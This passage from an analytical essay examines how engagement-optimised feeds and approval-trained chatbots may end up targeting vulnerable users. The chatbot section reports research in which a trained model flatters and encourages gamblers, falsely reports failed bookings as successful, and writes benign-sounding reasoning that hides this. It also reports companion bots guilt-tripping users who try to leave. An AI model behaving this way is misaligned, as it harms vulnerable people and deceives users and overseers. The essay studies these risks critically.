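8 × (1 − p) + 26 × p = 8 + 18p

which exceeds 20 seconds only when p is above two-thirds. General clues about mood would rarely reach that level. In the earlier example of a moderately accurate depression classifier, only 20.6% of the flagged users were depressed. If the vulnerable group made up the same share of some set of users, the expected watch time would be 11.7 seconds, and the platform would go on showing them ordinary videos.

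But a feed can also show a user a distress video and measure the reaction. Suppose 5% of users are vulnerable, and they watch such videos past the 15-second mark 80% of the time, while other users do so 20% of the time. Each time a user watches past that mark, the odds that they are vulnerable quadruple. After a user does this for three clips in a row, the odds have risen from 1:19 to 64:19, a probability of 77%, and the expected watch time for a fourth clip is 21.9 seconds, enough to rank it above an ordinary video. Out of 1,000 users, about 26 of the 50 vulnerable ones and 8 of the other 950 would watch past the mark on all of the first three clips. A real ranking model would only learn that people who stay for three clips of this kind tend to stay for the fourth, without calculating the odds that they are vulnerable.

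The model is much simpler than any real feed, which also predicts likes, shares and complaints and usually mixes subjects for variety. It also assumes that vulnerable people, and only they, watch distress videos for longer. In practice, someone who isn't vulnerable but likes sad films would get the same feed. Still, the model shows that incidental targeting requires only a difference in behaviour between two groups and a ranking that learns from each user. Researchers can also test its prediction that vulnerable users could receive very different content from other users, even if the two groups say they like similar things.

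### Exposure and likes on TikTok

The best evidence so far concerns eating disorders. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) analyzed TikTok records from 42 people with eating disorders, 76% of whom had anorexia, and 49 healthy controls. TikTok had delivered 1.03 million videos to these 91 people over one month. The study looked for four categories of video relevant to eating disorders. The most extreme category was toxic videos similar to "pro-anorexia" material, which presents the illness as something to aspire to. *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, an article by a psychotherapist, quotes how much more of each category the people with eating disorders received.

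| Category | Excess among users with eating disorders | Ratio to healthy controls |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | +146% | about 2.5 |
| Dieting | +335% | about 4.4 |
| Exercise | +142% | about 2.4 |
| Toxic eating-disorder videos | +4,343% | about 44 |

The last ratio is easy to misread, because 44 times a very small number can still be small. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, gives amounts for 42 TikTok users with eating disorders, probably the same people. They received an average of 5,871 videos in a month, of which 39 carried pro-eating-disorder hashtags. Such videos made up 0.3% of the median participant's feed and 20% of the most exposed participant's. A ratio between groups doesn't show how widely exposure varied among the people with eating disorders.

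*TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026), a review of the field, reports that people with eating disorders were slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos, for example by liking them, but much more likely to be shown them. It suggests that the feed responds mainly to passive signals such as watch time. The toy model predicts this too, but the researchers inferred it from the weak link with likes and did not show directly that watch time was responsible. The review also lists searches, replays, profile visits and clicks on hashtags among TikTok's signals, so a woman who searched for low-calorie recipes every night and never pressed like could have produced the same pattern.

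The comparison rules out some simpler explanations. Both groups used TikTok for about the same amount of time, so the patients did not see more dieting videos just because they saw more videos. The researchers worked from records of what TikTok had delivered, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But the study covers a million videos from only 91 users, and the two groups may have differed in interests or habits that had nothing to do with illness. The comparison also doesn't show whether the illness or the unusual feed came first.

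*Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues, 2026), an independent review of 58 articles, singles out the 2024 study for using participants' own data and describes a "dangerous synergy" between the feed and the attention of users with eating disorders. It also finds that the wider research on TikTok, body image and eating disorders has mixed results and relies mostly on young white women. Most of the detailed evidence on exposure comes from one group in Melbourne, and it would be considerably stronger if a second team repeated the comparison elsewhere.

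Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel (2024), in *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content*, surveyed 230 undergraduates about what they engaged with on TikTok, what it recommended to them, how often they compared themselves with better-looking people online, and what eating-disorder symptoms they had. Students who engaged more with videos about appearance and eating reported that such videos made up more of their recommendations, and these students tended to have more symptoms. Neither screen time nor a general tendency to like and comment had such an association with symptoms.

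Griffiths and colleagues write in their review that this study "demonstrated" that engagement predicts recommendations, which is too strong a claim for one round of questionnaires. A student preoccupied with her weight may notice and remember dieting videos that her flatmate scrolls past, and so report more of them even if their feeds were identical. Dondzilo and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The study is most useful for the contrast with screen time, which fits the Melbourne finding that the content of the feed differs between groups even when the hours spent on it do not.

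### Recovery videos and what comes with them

Some guidance for people with eating disorders recommends following accounts about recovery. To test how safe this is, Griffiths and colleagues examined 250 TikTok posts from ten popular recovery hashtags. Half contained elements that reinforce eating disorders, such as calorie counts, comparisons of bodies before and after weight change, or descriptions that romanticize starving. More than half contained material supporting recovery, and many had both.

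The 42 participants received an average of 139 recovery videos in the month, more than three times the number of pro-eating-disorder videos. But participants who received more recovery videos also tended to receive more pro-eating-disorder videos. The rank correlation between the two counts was 0.91, where 1 means that both counts rank the participants in the same order. It was still 0.81 after adjusting for the total number of TikTok videos each person received. The researchers excluded videos with both kinds of hashtag, about a quarter of the total, so double counting does not explain the correlation.

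One explanation is what the paper calls algorithmic linkage. Recovery videos and pro-anorexia videos appeal to overlapping audiences, so a system that learns from audiences will treat interest in one as a sign of interest in the other. The paper cites Golbeck's study of Pinterest, in which viewing recovery posts led the site to recommend posts that reinforce eating disorders. The TikTok data cannot show whether recovery videos led to pro-anorexia videos, because the researchers did not examine which kind arrived first. Alternatively, people who are most preoccupied with food may look for both.

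In interviews for *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025), some of the 17 young British participants with experience of disordered eating recalled watching a recovery video on TikTok and then finding pro-eating-disorder videos in their feeds. The 31 British adults in the study behind Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* also reported that Instagram and TikTok repeatedly steered them towards diet and appearance content, though they found support and recovery content there too. Interviewees choose whether to take part, and their accounts cannot establish why a video appeared. But the accounts suggest that a feed may show the same videos to someone trying to get well and someone getting worse, if both leave the same data for it to learn from.

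### Meta's study of teenagers on Instagram

Platforms can study exposure with much better data than outsiders have, and Meta has done so. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal document in which Meta's researchers reported that "eating disorder adjacent content" was considerably more common in the feeds of teenagers who said they regularly felt unhappy with their bodies after using Instagram than in those of other teenagers. The label covered prominent displays of chests, buttocks or thighs, explicit judgements about body types, and posts about disordered eating or negative body image.

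According to 段智恆's Chinese-language report on the Reuters story for the financial news site cnyes, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and then sampled the posts they saw over three months. Such content made up 10.5% of what was seen by the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, compared with 3.3% for the others. Posts that Meta classed as adult themes, risky behaviour, or violence and suffering made up another 27% of what the 223 saw, almost twice the share for their peers.

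Meta's researchers cautioned that they had found only a correlation and that some of the teenagers might have looked for the material. Another problem is that they grouped girls by whether Instagram made them unhappy with their bodies, not by whether they were already unhappy before they opened the app. A girl whose feed happens to contain many pictures of thin models is more likely to say yes, so the threefold difference could have arisen even if the feed had never adapted to any existing insecurity. The TikTok comparison is less prone to this problem because a clinical diagnosis does not depend on what a person thinks of TikTok.

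Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and making its products safer. He also said Meta was working to bring what teenagers see into line with PG-13 film standards. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, and four nonprofit groups called Instagram's safety measures for teenagers "woefully ineffective" in a report covered by AP News' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises* (2025).

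If a company does not know that its feed shows more body-focused posts to insecure teenagers, it is targeting them incidentally at most. Once its own staff have measured the difference, keeping the ranking unchanged is a decision, even if nobody wanted the result.

### Test accounts

A sock-puppet account is a fake account that auditors set up to see what a platform shows a certain kind of user. The auditors control everything the account does, so its activity doesn't reflect a real person's unhappiness with their body. If disturbing recommendations appear after one small action, the auditors know that the platform chose them without any further activity from the account.

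For *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, opened Instagram accounts, one of which gave the user's age as 14. After a test account followed a single account associated with eating disorders, Instagram began recommending similar ones. In another case, the group followed a verified figure who had more than 700,000 followers and was popular among "thinfluencers", and Instagram suggested accounts that promote anorexia. Following someone is an explicit signal, and the test covered suggested accounts, not the order of posts in the feed. Still, it shows Instagram recommending extreme accounts to a user who had followed a popular one and had not asked for them.

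Another test, covered in The Takeout's *TikTok Algorithm Shows Teens Eating Disorder Content Within Minutes*, found that TikTok recommended videos about self-harm and eating disorders to 13-year-old users in less than half an hour. This speed is plausible because the average TikTok video lasts about 30 seconds, so half an hour gives the system about 60 reactions to learn from, and more if the user skips videos quickly.

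Both tests predate Meta's current restrictions on teenagers' accounts, so they provide little evidence about today's settings. Even an up-to-date test shows only how a platform responds to a script. An account scripted to linger on every diet video behaves more consistently than most real teenagers, who also watch videos of football and their friends. Auditors can use such tests to show that a feed can narrow around a vulnerability, but they need real users' records to find out how often it does.

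### Do users seek these videos out?

Another possible explanation is that people with eating disorders see more dieting videos because they want to see them. The *Social Media Community Report* (2026), a survey by the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), provides some evidence for this. People who said that social media had triggered eating-disorder thoughts or behaviours were more than four times as likely as those who said it had not to have joined a private group about dieting or "thinspiration" (images meant to inspire weight loss), and joining a private group is a deliberate act.

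Griffiths and colleagues describe two more studies with similar findings. Pruccoli and colleagues studied 78 children and adolescents with eating disorders, 59% of whom said TikTok reduced their self-esteem. Those who said so were more likely to have searched for and browsed videos about dieting and recovery. Strickland and colleagues followed 252 female students for nine weeks and found that those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with restrictive dieting videos. Griffiths and colleagues note that the second study's analysis did not separate differences between students from changes within each student, so it does not clearly show that anyone's behaviour changed.

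Other users say they receive such videos without looking for them. *TikTok, Body Image Content, and User Wellbeing* reports that 51.7% of the users surveyed said they did not search for content about body image, diet or fitness but came across it because of TikTok's algorithm. People in the NEDA survey who said social media had triggered them spent almost the same time online as the others, but were twice as likely to find body-focused content difficult to avoid even when they tried. One respondent had blocked everything that seemed disordered, "and still it finds its way into my feed". These are self-reports, and people may be reluctant to admit to searches they are ashamed of, but they would be unlikely to block content they simply wanted to watch.

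Interviews by Parnell and colleagues suggest that it is too crude to distinguish only between people who seek out content and people who are fed it. One of their three themes is "morbid curiosity", a strong impulse to watch videos about eating disorders even when a person feels that they are unhelpful. "You know you shouldn't, but you do," said a woman with anorexia. She had not searched for the video she watched, and watching it was not a request for more, but in TikTok's records her impulse may look just like interest.

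The same woman said that pressing "not interested" did not seem to work reliably, and the TikTok user with obsessive compulsive disorder reported the same. In the toy model, the button could fail because its effect is too small. Suppose that pressing it takes 5 seconds off the predicted watch time of every similar video. For a vulnerable user, distress videos would fall from 26 seconds to 21 and still rank above ordinary ones at 20. The button would change the ranking only if the platform subtracted more than 6 seconds, so the platform decides how much a user's stated wish counts against her behaviour. Griffiths and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether using TikTok's button, blocking creators or resetting the feed breaks the cycle for people with eating disorders.

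Even if users do seek the videos out, the feed may still play a part. A search explains its own results, but not why similar videos keep appearing for weeks afterwards, if they do. To separate the feed's effect from that of users' own searching, researchers would have to randomly assign people with the same vulnerability to a personalized or an unpersonalized feed and compare what they see. None of the studies described here did that. The evidence for incidental targeting is therefore strong that vulnerable users see different content, but weaker on how much of the difference the ranking adds to what they would have found for themselves.

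Ysabel Gerrard, a lecturer in digital media at the University of Sheffield, thinks people often wrongly blame algorithms. In The Independent's *‘Being fed that content messed with my head’*, she argues that if platforms removed content that breaks their rules, no algorithm could recommend it. TikTok says in the same article that it is working to remove content that "promotes or glorifies eating disorders". Removal would deal with the toxic videos if moderators could find them all. But the posts in Meta's study broke no rule, and dieting and exercise videos are harmless to most people who watch them. A platform has no good reason to delete a salad recipe, but its ranking controls how many of them a woman with anorexia sees in an evening.

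## How chatbots can learn which users to manipulate

Training a chatbot on people's approval makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of reply they rated highly, whatever the reason for the rating. People may approve of good advice, but they may also approve of flattery, a comforting falsehood, or permission to do something they already wanted to do.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls users gameable if a chatbot can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. Most people are gameable in some situations, since they don't give negative feedback for a lie they haven't discovered. In other situations only a few people are, such as those who respond positively when a chatbot tells them that one more bet can't hurt.

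What a chatbot can learn also depends on who rates its replies. When developers pay people to compare replies, the model usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can only learn what pleases such raters on average. When users rate the replies, the conversation contains information about the rater, and training can link users' characteristics to the replies they reward.

### The reward for telling users apart

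Suppose many people tell a chatbot that they want to go gambling. All of them rate frank advice 7 out of 10. Gameable users, who are 2% of the total, rate encouragement 9, and the rest rate it 2. A chatbot that encourages everybody averages 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14, compared with 7 for one that is frank with everybody. A chatbot that encourages only the gameable users averages 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 7 = 7.04, the highest average possible. This raises the average by only 0.04, but training uses the ratings of individual conversations, and in each conversation with a gameable user, encouragement earns a 9 instead of a 7.

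A chatbot usually can't be certain which kind of user it has. If p is the probability that a user is gameable, encouragement earns more than frank advice when

9p + 2(1 − p) > 7

which requires p to be above 5/7, or about 71%. The threshold depends on how much the other users dislike being encouraged. If they would rate it 6.5 instead of 2, the threshold falls to 20%, and if they slightly preferred it to frank advice, the highest-scoring policy would be to encourage everybody. Training on approval should therefore spread mild flattery widely, and confine replies that would appal most people to the few who welcome them.

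### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether chatbots can learn which users to manipulate. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had a larger model write about 130,000 opening situations. The small model replied to a sample of these, and another language model, playing the user, rated each reply from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the small model towards the thumbs-up conversations and away from the thumbs-down ones, had it hold new conversations, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. The experiment covered four settings.

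| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants to give in to a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
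| Political questions | The user's question reveals their politics | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

When every simulated user was gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one example, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards asks whether she may take medicine from work and sell it to buy more cards. The trained model replies that her plan is clever and that it is proud of her.

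Not everyone who confides in a chatbot would reward such a reply, so for the therapy setting the researchers mixed gameable users with others who preferred sound advice. The model received a background note on each user, the way a commercial chatbot receives saved memories. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving the rest appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell.

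The researchers also had a model trained this way write out its reasoning before replying. The written reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so it is weak evidence of anything like intent. But a developer who checked for manipulation by reading it might see only concern for the user's welfare.

Two remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to filter out conversations it judged harmful helped more, though not reliably. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

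Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues tested for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them when they are wrong. After training with users of whom 2% were gameable, the model scored no worse than before. The tests consist of quiz questions, poems, arguments and half-finished sentences, none of which resemble a gullible user asking whether to start smoking again. Extra safety training improved some scores without making the therapy advice much safer.

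### Would this happen in a real product?

The researchers planted this cue, and a note implying that a user is gullible is almost an instruction to manipulate that user. They therefore ran further versions of the experiment, in which half the users were gameable. In one, the groups differed only in favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the model learned to use this difference faster than it had learned to use gullibility. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

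These results show that the model can use any characteristic that correlates with gameability, even one that doesn't refer to weakness, so a latent representation that no engineer ever named could be enough. But half the users were gameable in the experiments with subtle cues, and the cue was very clear in the experiment where only 2% were. Nobody has shown the effect when gameable users are rare and the cues are subtle, which is probably much harder. With the ratings in the gambling example, the probability that a user is gameable would have to rise from 2% to 71%, which would take a cue more than 120 times as common among gameable users as among others. The moderately accurate depression classifier in the earlier example has a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, and a flag that accurate would raise the probability from 2% to only about 4.5%.

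Real users sometimes supply much stronger evidence of their vulnerability. For example, a woman might write every night for a month that she does whatever the chatbot tells her, which is clearer evidence than a classifier's inference. Long conversations and saved memories both make such evidence more likely.

A second doubt is that the feedback was simulated. In most settings, the "user" was another copy of the same small model, told whom to imitate. The researchers acknowledge that some of the situations were also artificial. The booking tool always failed, and users who tried something harmful always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real people need to behave like their gameable users for the concern to hold. That is reasonable, but a simulation cannot establish how large the minority is. The researchers also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which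 training on human judgements led models to mislead real people, although with less at stake.

The model was also small and is now old, though the researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has more than three times as many parameters. Developers have since improved their safety training, which should make such behaviour rarer, but stronger training methods are also better at finding whatever earns a reward. The 2024 experiment can't show which effect is larger. It also didn't reproduce large companies' training, which combines users' ratings with several other signals.

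### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

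OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response. The user trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage patterns. A more flattering model tends to do well on these measures, so they are a poor check on a model that was rewarded in training for pleasing people.

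The episode partly answers the objection about simulated feedback, because real ratings, mixed with other signals in a large commercial system, probably helped make a model worse in the way the theory predicts. However, it is not an example of targeting. The flattery was widespread enough for OpenAI to recognize it within days, and the company has not reported whether some kinds of user got more of it than others. A change confined to 2% of users would have been much harder to notice.

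People's ratings do not always favour flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large collections of human judgements about chatbot replies. In all three, people chose the reply that agreed more with the user more often than the one that agreed less, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Agreement was often popular where it was justified.

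The collections of human feedback differed when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, people favoured agreement by 23.4 points. In a collection designed to capture diverse values, people slightly preferred less agreement. So not all human feedback rewards flattery, but Chatbot Arena, the source most like a thumbs-up button, rewarded it heavily on the kind of personal question where a vulnerable user might most need to hear a different opinion.

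### What a saved profile does to agreement

Memory can also make a chatbot treat users differently, even without training on their feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages in which invented users made claims that called for correction, qualification or caution. They gave these messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing a matching profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the match with the user caused the increase, not the extra text.

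Every model became more agreeable, but the increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, an older and cheaper model, and only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The users and their profiles were synthetic, and the study measured agreement with mistaken claims, not responses to illness. Still, the results are direct causal evidence that information about a person changes a chatbot's replies in a way nobody requested.

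Other studies find that sycophancy depends partly on how a system stores information. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models using memory software were more sycophantic than models that reread the earlier conversations. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from a conversation. A plausible reason is that the notes keep the user's opinions but drop the chatbot's corrections, since one remedy the researchers proposed was to include the chatbot's side of the conversation. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked memory profiles to greater agreement, with exceptions such as Llama 4 Scout, which may have been bad at compiling the profiles. OpenAI said it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase.

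Personalization can be dangerous for vulnerable people because a chatbot's profile of them can include the vulnerability. If a chatbot has recorded that a user considers himself a burden to his family, and its replies drift towards the views in his profile, it may become less likely to dispute that belief, even though it is the one that most needs disputing. None of these studies tested this with patients.

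Leaving the profile out would also have drawbacks. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a model trained for the average user serves nobody well. For example, a chatbot that explains a diagnosis should adapt to how much medicine the patient understands. Gârbacea recognizes the risk of manipulation and thinks fixed safety limits can manage it. But the proposal would also have models learn continuously from engagement and the flow of conversation, and those signals create the incentive to manipulate.

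### Companion apps and the moment of goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on six popular apps. It exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies emotionally pressured the user to stay, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, some suggested that the chatbot would suffer, and some described physically holding the user back. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, did this in none of its 200 replies.

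The researchers then tested whether such pressure works. In an experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. On average, people who received an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages, while those told that the chatbot had one more thing it wanted to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment or guilt, explained the extra engagement. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

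An engagement objective would count those extra messages as a success, even though many of the people sending them were trying to leave. This is strong evidence that maximizing engagement can conflict with what users want. The study is less informative about targeting, because the apps pressured new users after four messages, before they could have learned much about them. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the pressure is default behaviour. The study also doesn't show whether the companies wrote the tactic into their instructions or the models picked it up in training.

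Even a plea to stay that a chatbot makes to every user by default can affect some people more than others. A lonely man who finds it painful to disappoint anyone may take twenty minutes to leave, while someone else laughs and closes the app. Memory could make the plea more effective. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Kirk and colleagues in which users saw a chatbot with access to earlier conversations as more like a friend and less like a tool.

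### How much does knowing the person add?

If generic pressure works this well, a chatbot may gain little from information about the individual user. Researchers have studied this mainly by testing whether personalized messages persuade better than general ones, and the results are mixed.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write adverts and political appeals for particular personalities. Extraverts, for example, found an iPhone advert written for extraverts more persuasive. The effects were less consistent for other traits, and the effect on how much people would pay disappeared in a stricter experiment where each participant saw only one version of an advert. The researchers did not test neuroticism (low emotional stability), the trait closest to a psychological vulnerability, on the grounds that a message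 written for calm people also appeals to anxious ones.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated social and political questions with either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had six facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81.2% higher than with a human debater. In that widely quoted comparison, the human debaters didn't have these facts. The difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them, which isolates the effect of personalization, was only just statistically significant.

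The largest study found that personalization made chatbots only very slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They tested several ways of personalizing the models' arguments, including training models on people's attitudes, their explanations of those attitudes and nine other personal facts. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to pack its arguments with information added 2.29 points.

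Several later studies found similar results. Yazan's *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested 407 participants on a fictional, non-political scenario about which they had no prior opinions, and found that a neutral assistant with no information about the user persuaded best. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by testing an assistant that covertly argued one side of the debate about a universal basic income. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that active persuasion worked very well as a general technique: a chatbot instructed to persuade led 61.2% of people to choose a sponsored product, compared with about 22% when a search page merely displayed such products prominently.

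Researchers disagree about what the small effects mean. An earlier study found no benefit from tailoring political messages to demographic facts, but Teeny and Matz objected that psychological information might have worked better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that demographic facts strongly shape political attitudes and are the information campaigns have. But they agreed that their result does not show that personalization is ineffective in general.

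The study that comes closest to examining a passing mental state is also the smallest, with 24 participants. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot, which secretly received data on their heart rate and pupil size in some conversations. People's opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 53% of the conversations with these data and 26% of those without. But when the chatbot got the data, it also got instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, which may account for part of the difference.

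### From political opinions to fears and compulsions

A chatbot that tries to change someone's mind about taxes has to argue against an opinion, or at least supply one. The gamblers and smokers in the simulated therapy setting already wanted to gamble and smoke, and the model won their approval by giving them permission, which takes much less skill than persuasion. Knowing which users want permission may help a chatbot a lot, even if knowing someone's age and voting record barely helps it in a debate.

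The benefit of personalization also depends on how differently people respond. A good fact about tax policy will move many kinds of people a little in the same direction, so one well-informed argument suits nearly everyone. People vary far more in how they respond to a free-bet offer, or to the suggestion that a headache might be a tumour. The watch-time model of a feed and the experiment by Williams and colleagues both relied on such differences.

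The average gain of 0.43 points could also come from a shift of 21.5 points in 2% of people and none in the rest. Nothing suggests that this happened in the political experiments, but the researchers did not sort participants by psychological vulnerability.

There are also reasons to expect personalization to add less here. Someone with a severe compulsion may respond so strongly to a generic prompt that tailoring adds little. Deep fears may also be hard to shift in any direction. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, personalized GPT-4's advantage was no longer statistically significant on topics people held strong opinions about.

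The persuasion experiments are good evidence against the idea that a chatbot with a user's psychological profile can persuade anyone to do anything, but weak evidence about whether it can recognize someone who is already leaning toward a bad decision and agree with them. Testing this directly would require researchers to try to worsen real people's compulsions, which no ethics committee should allow, so the evidence will probably have to come from companies' existing records.

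### How far the second premise holds

Williams and colleagues could show that training chatbots on approval caused the selective behaviour because they controlled everything in the experiment, but all of their users were simulated. The evidence on feeds comes from records of real people, but researchers have not separated the effect of the ranking from that of users' own searching.

Feeds that optimize engagement therefore probably use information about vulnerability without anyone asking them to. It would be surprising if a ranking that learns from each user's watch time ignored differences in behaviour as large as those between people with and without an eating disorder. The evidence supports a weaker claim about chatbots. Information about a user can make many models agree when they shouldn't, and training on ratings can teach a model to single out the people who reward harmful advice.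 No published evidence shows that a commercial chatbot has learned to single people out in this way, although the tests that companies and researchers commonly run would probably not have revealed it.

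## When repeated exposure weakens a reaction and when it strengthens it

Showing a troubled person more of what troubles them does not always make them worse, because people often get used to what they encounter repeatedly. Someone who moves next to a railway line may hear every train in the first week and hardly any by the second month. But someone whose house has just been burgled may jump at a noise on the stairs, and jump more at the next one. The premise that exposure worsens some people's condition depends partly on whether a feed's user reacts more like the first person or the second. The average participant in the Melbourne research received 39 videos with pro-eating-disorder hashtags in a month, and the last might have had much less effect than the first, or more.

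The newcomer by the railway shows habituation, in which a reaction to a repeated stimulus weakens for reasons other than sensory or muscular fatigue. It would not be habituation if she had stopped hearing the trains because she was going deaf. The householder shows sensitization, in which a reaction strengthens with repetition or after an intense stimulus.

*A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) quotes the ten features in the standard description of habituation, which Rankin and colleagues revised in 2009. The reaction to a repeated stimulus declines towards some floor, often steeply at first and then more slowly. If the stimulus stops, the reaction recovers at least partly, so someone who has stopped noticing the trains near their home may hear them again after a fortnight's holiday. After several rounds of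 decline and recovery, people and animals habituate faster. Habituation is also fairly specific, so a person who sleeps through the trains will still wake up for a car alarm. A different stimulus can also bring back the reaction to the original one, which psychologists call dishabituation.

Researchers have found most of these features in animals from worms to mammals. However, much of the evidence concerns simple reflexes, which are very different from a frightened person's reactions to what they see on a phone.

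### Two processes at once

In *Habituation*, Groves and Thompson (1970) proposed the dual-process theory, in which repetition sets off two independent processes, one that weakens the response and one that strengthens it, and the observed response is their net result. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* (Poon and Young, 2006) explains that the theory assumed habituation happens in the direct pathway from stimulus to response, and sensitization in a separate "state system" that sets the animal's general level of arousal.

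The theory drew on experiments in which cats pulled back a leg in response to repeated electrical stimulation and rats startled at loud noises. A visual stimulus could temporarily increase the rats' startle response to the noise. Unlike habituation to the noise, a rise in general arousal would explain this, because an aroused animal reacts more to many things. Sensitization therefore tends to spread more widely than habituation. EBSCO's *Animal habituation and sensitization* lists among the theory's assumptions that sensitization spreads to similar stimuli and tends to fade without further stimulation.

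The intensity of the stimulus has the most influence on whether habituation or sensitization predominates. Weak stimuli produce faster habituation, and very intense ones may produce no observable decline in the reaction. Habituation may still have occurred in those cases. According to *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, an encyclopedia entry, sensitization can mask habituation and may fade sooner, so that the habituation appears only in a later session. For example, a person could feel worse at the end of an evening of frightening videos and still react less to the same videos a few days later.

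A reaction usually declines faster when stimuli come in quick succession, but it also recovers faster afterwards. Schmid, Wilson and Rankin write in *Habituation Mechanisms and Their Impact on Cognitive Function* that wider spacing slows habituation and makes it last longer. When an intense stimulus repeats quickly, arousal can build up because each new exposure arrives before the arousal from the last one has faded.

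A new stimulus can restore a reaction that has weakened through habituation, but not every new stimulus does. Stahlman and colleagues (2011) tested this on crabs that had habituated to the sight of a predator. Ten seconds of noise at 89 decibels did not significantly restore their withdrawal response, but fifty seconds at 95 decibels did. The researchers suggest that such a noise both distracts and sensitizes the crabs, so novelty may matter less than how much the new stimulus arouses the animal.

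A person's state beforehand matters too. Someone who is already tense, short of sleep or frightened starts with the state system partly switched on. A viewer can therefore be calm when a video appears on Tuesday and easily alarmed when it appears again on Friday, which is one reason counting exposures will not predict a person's reaction.

### A small numerical model

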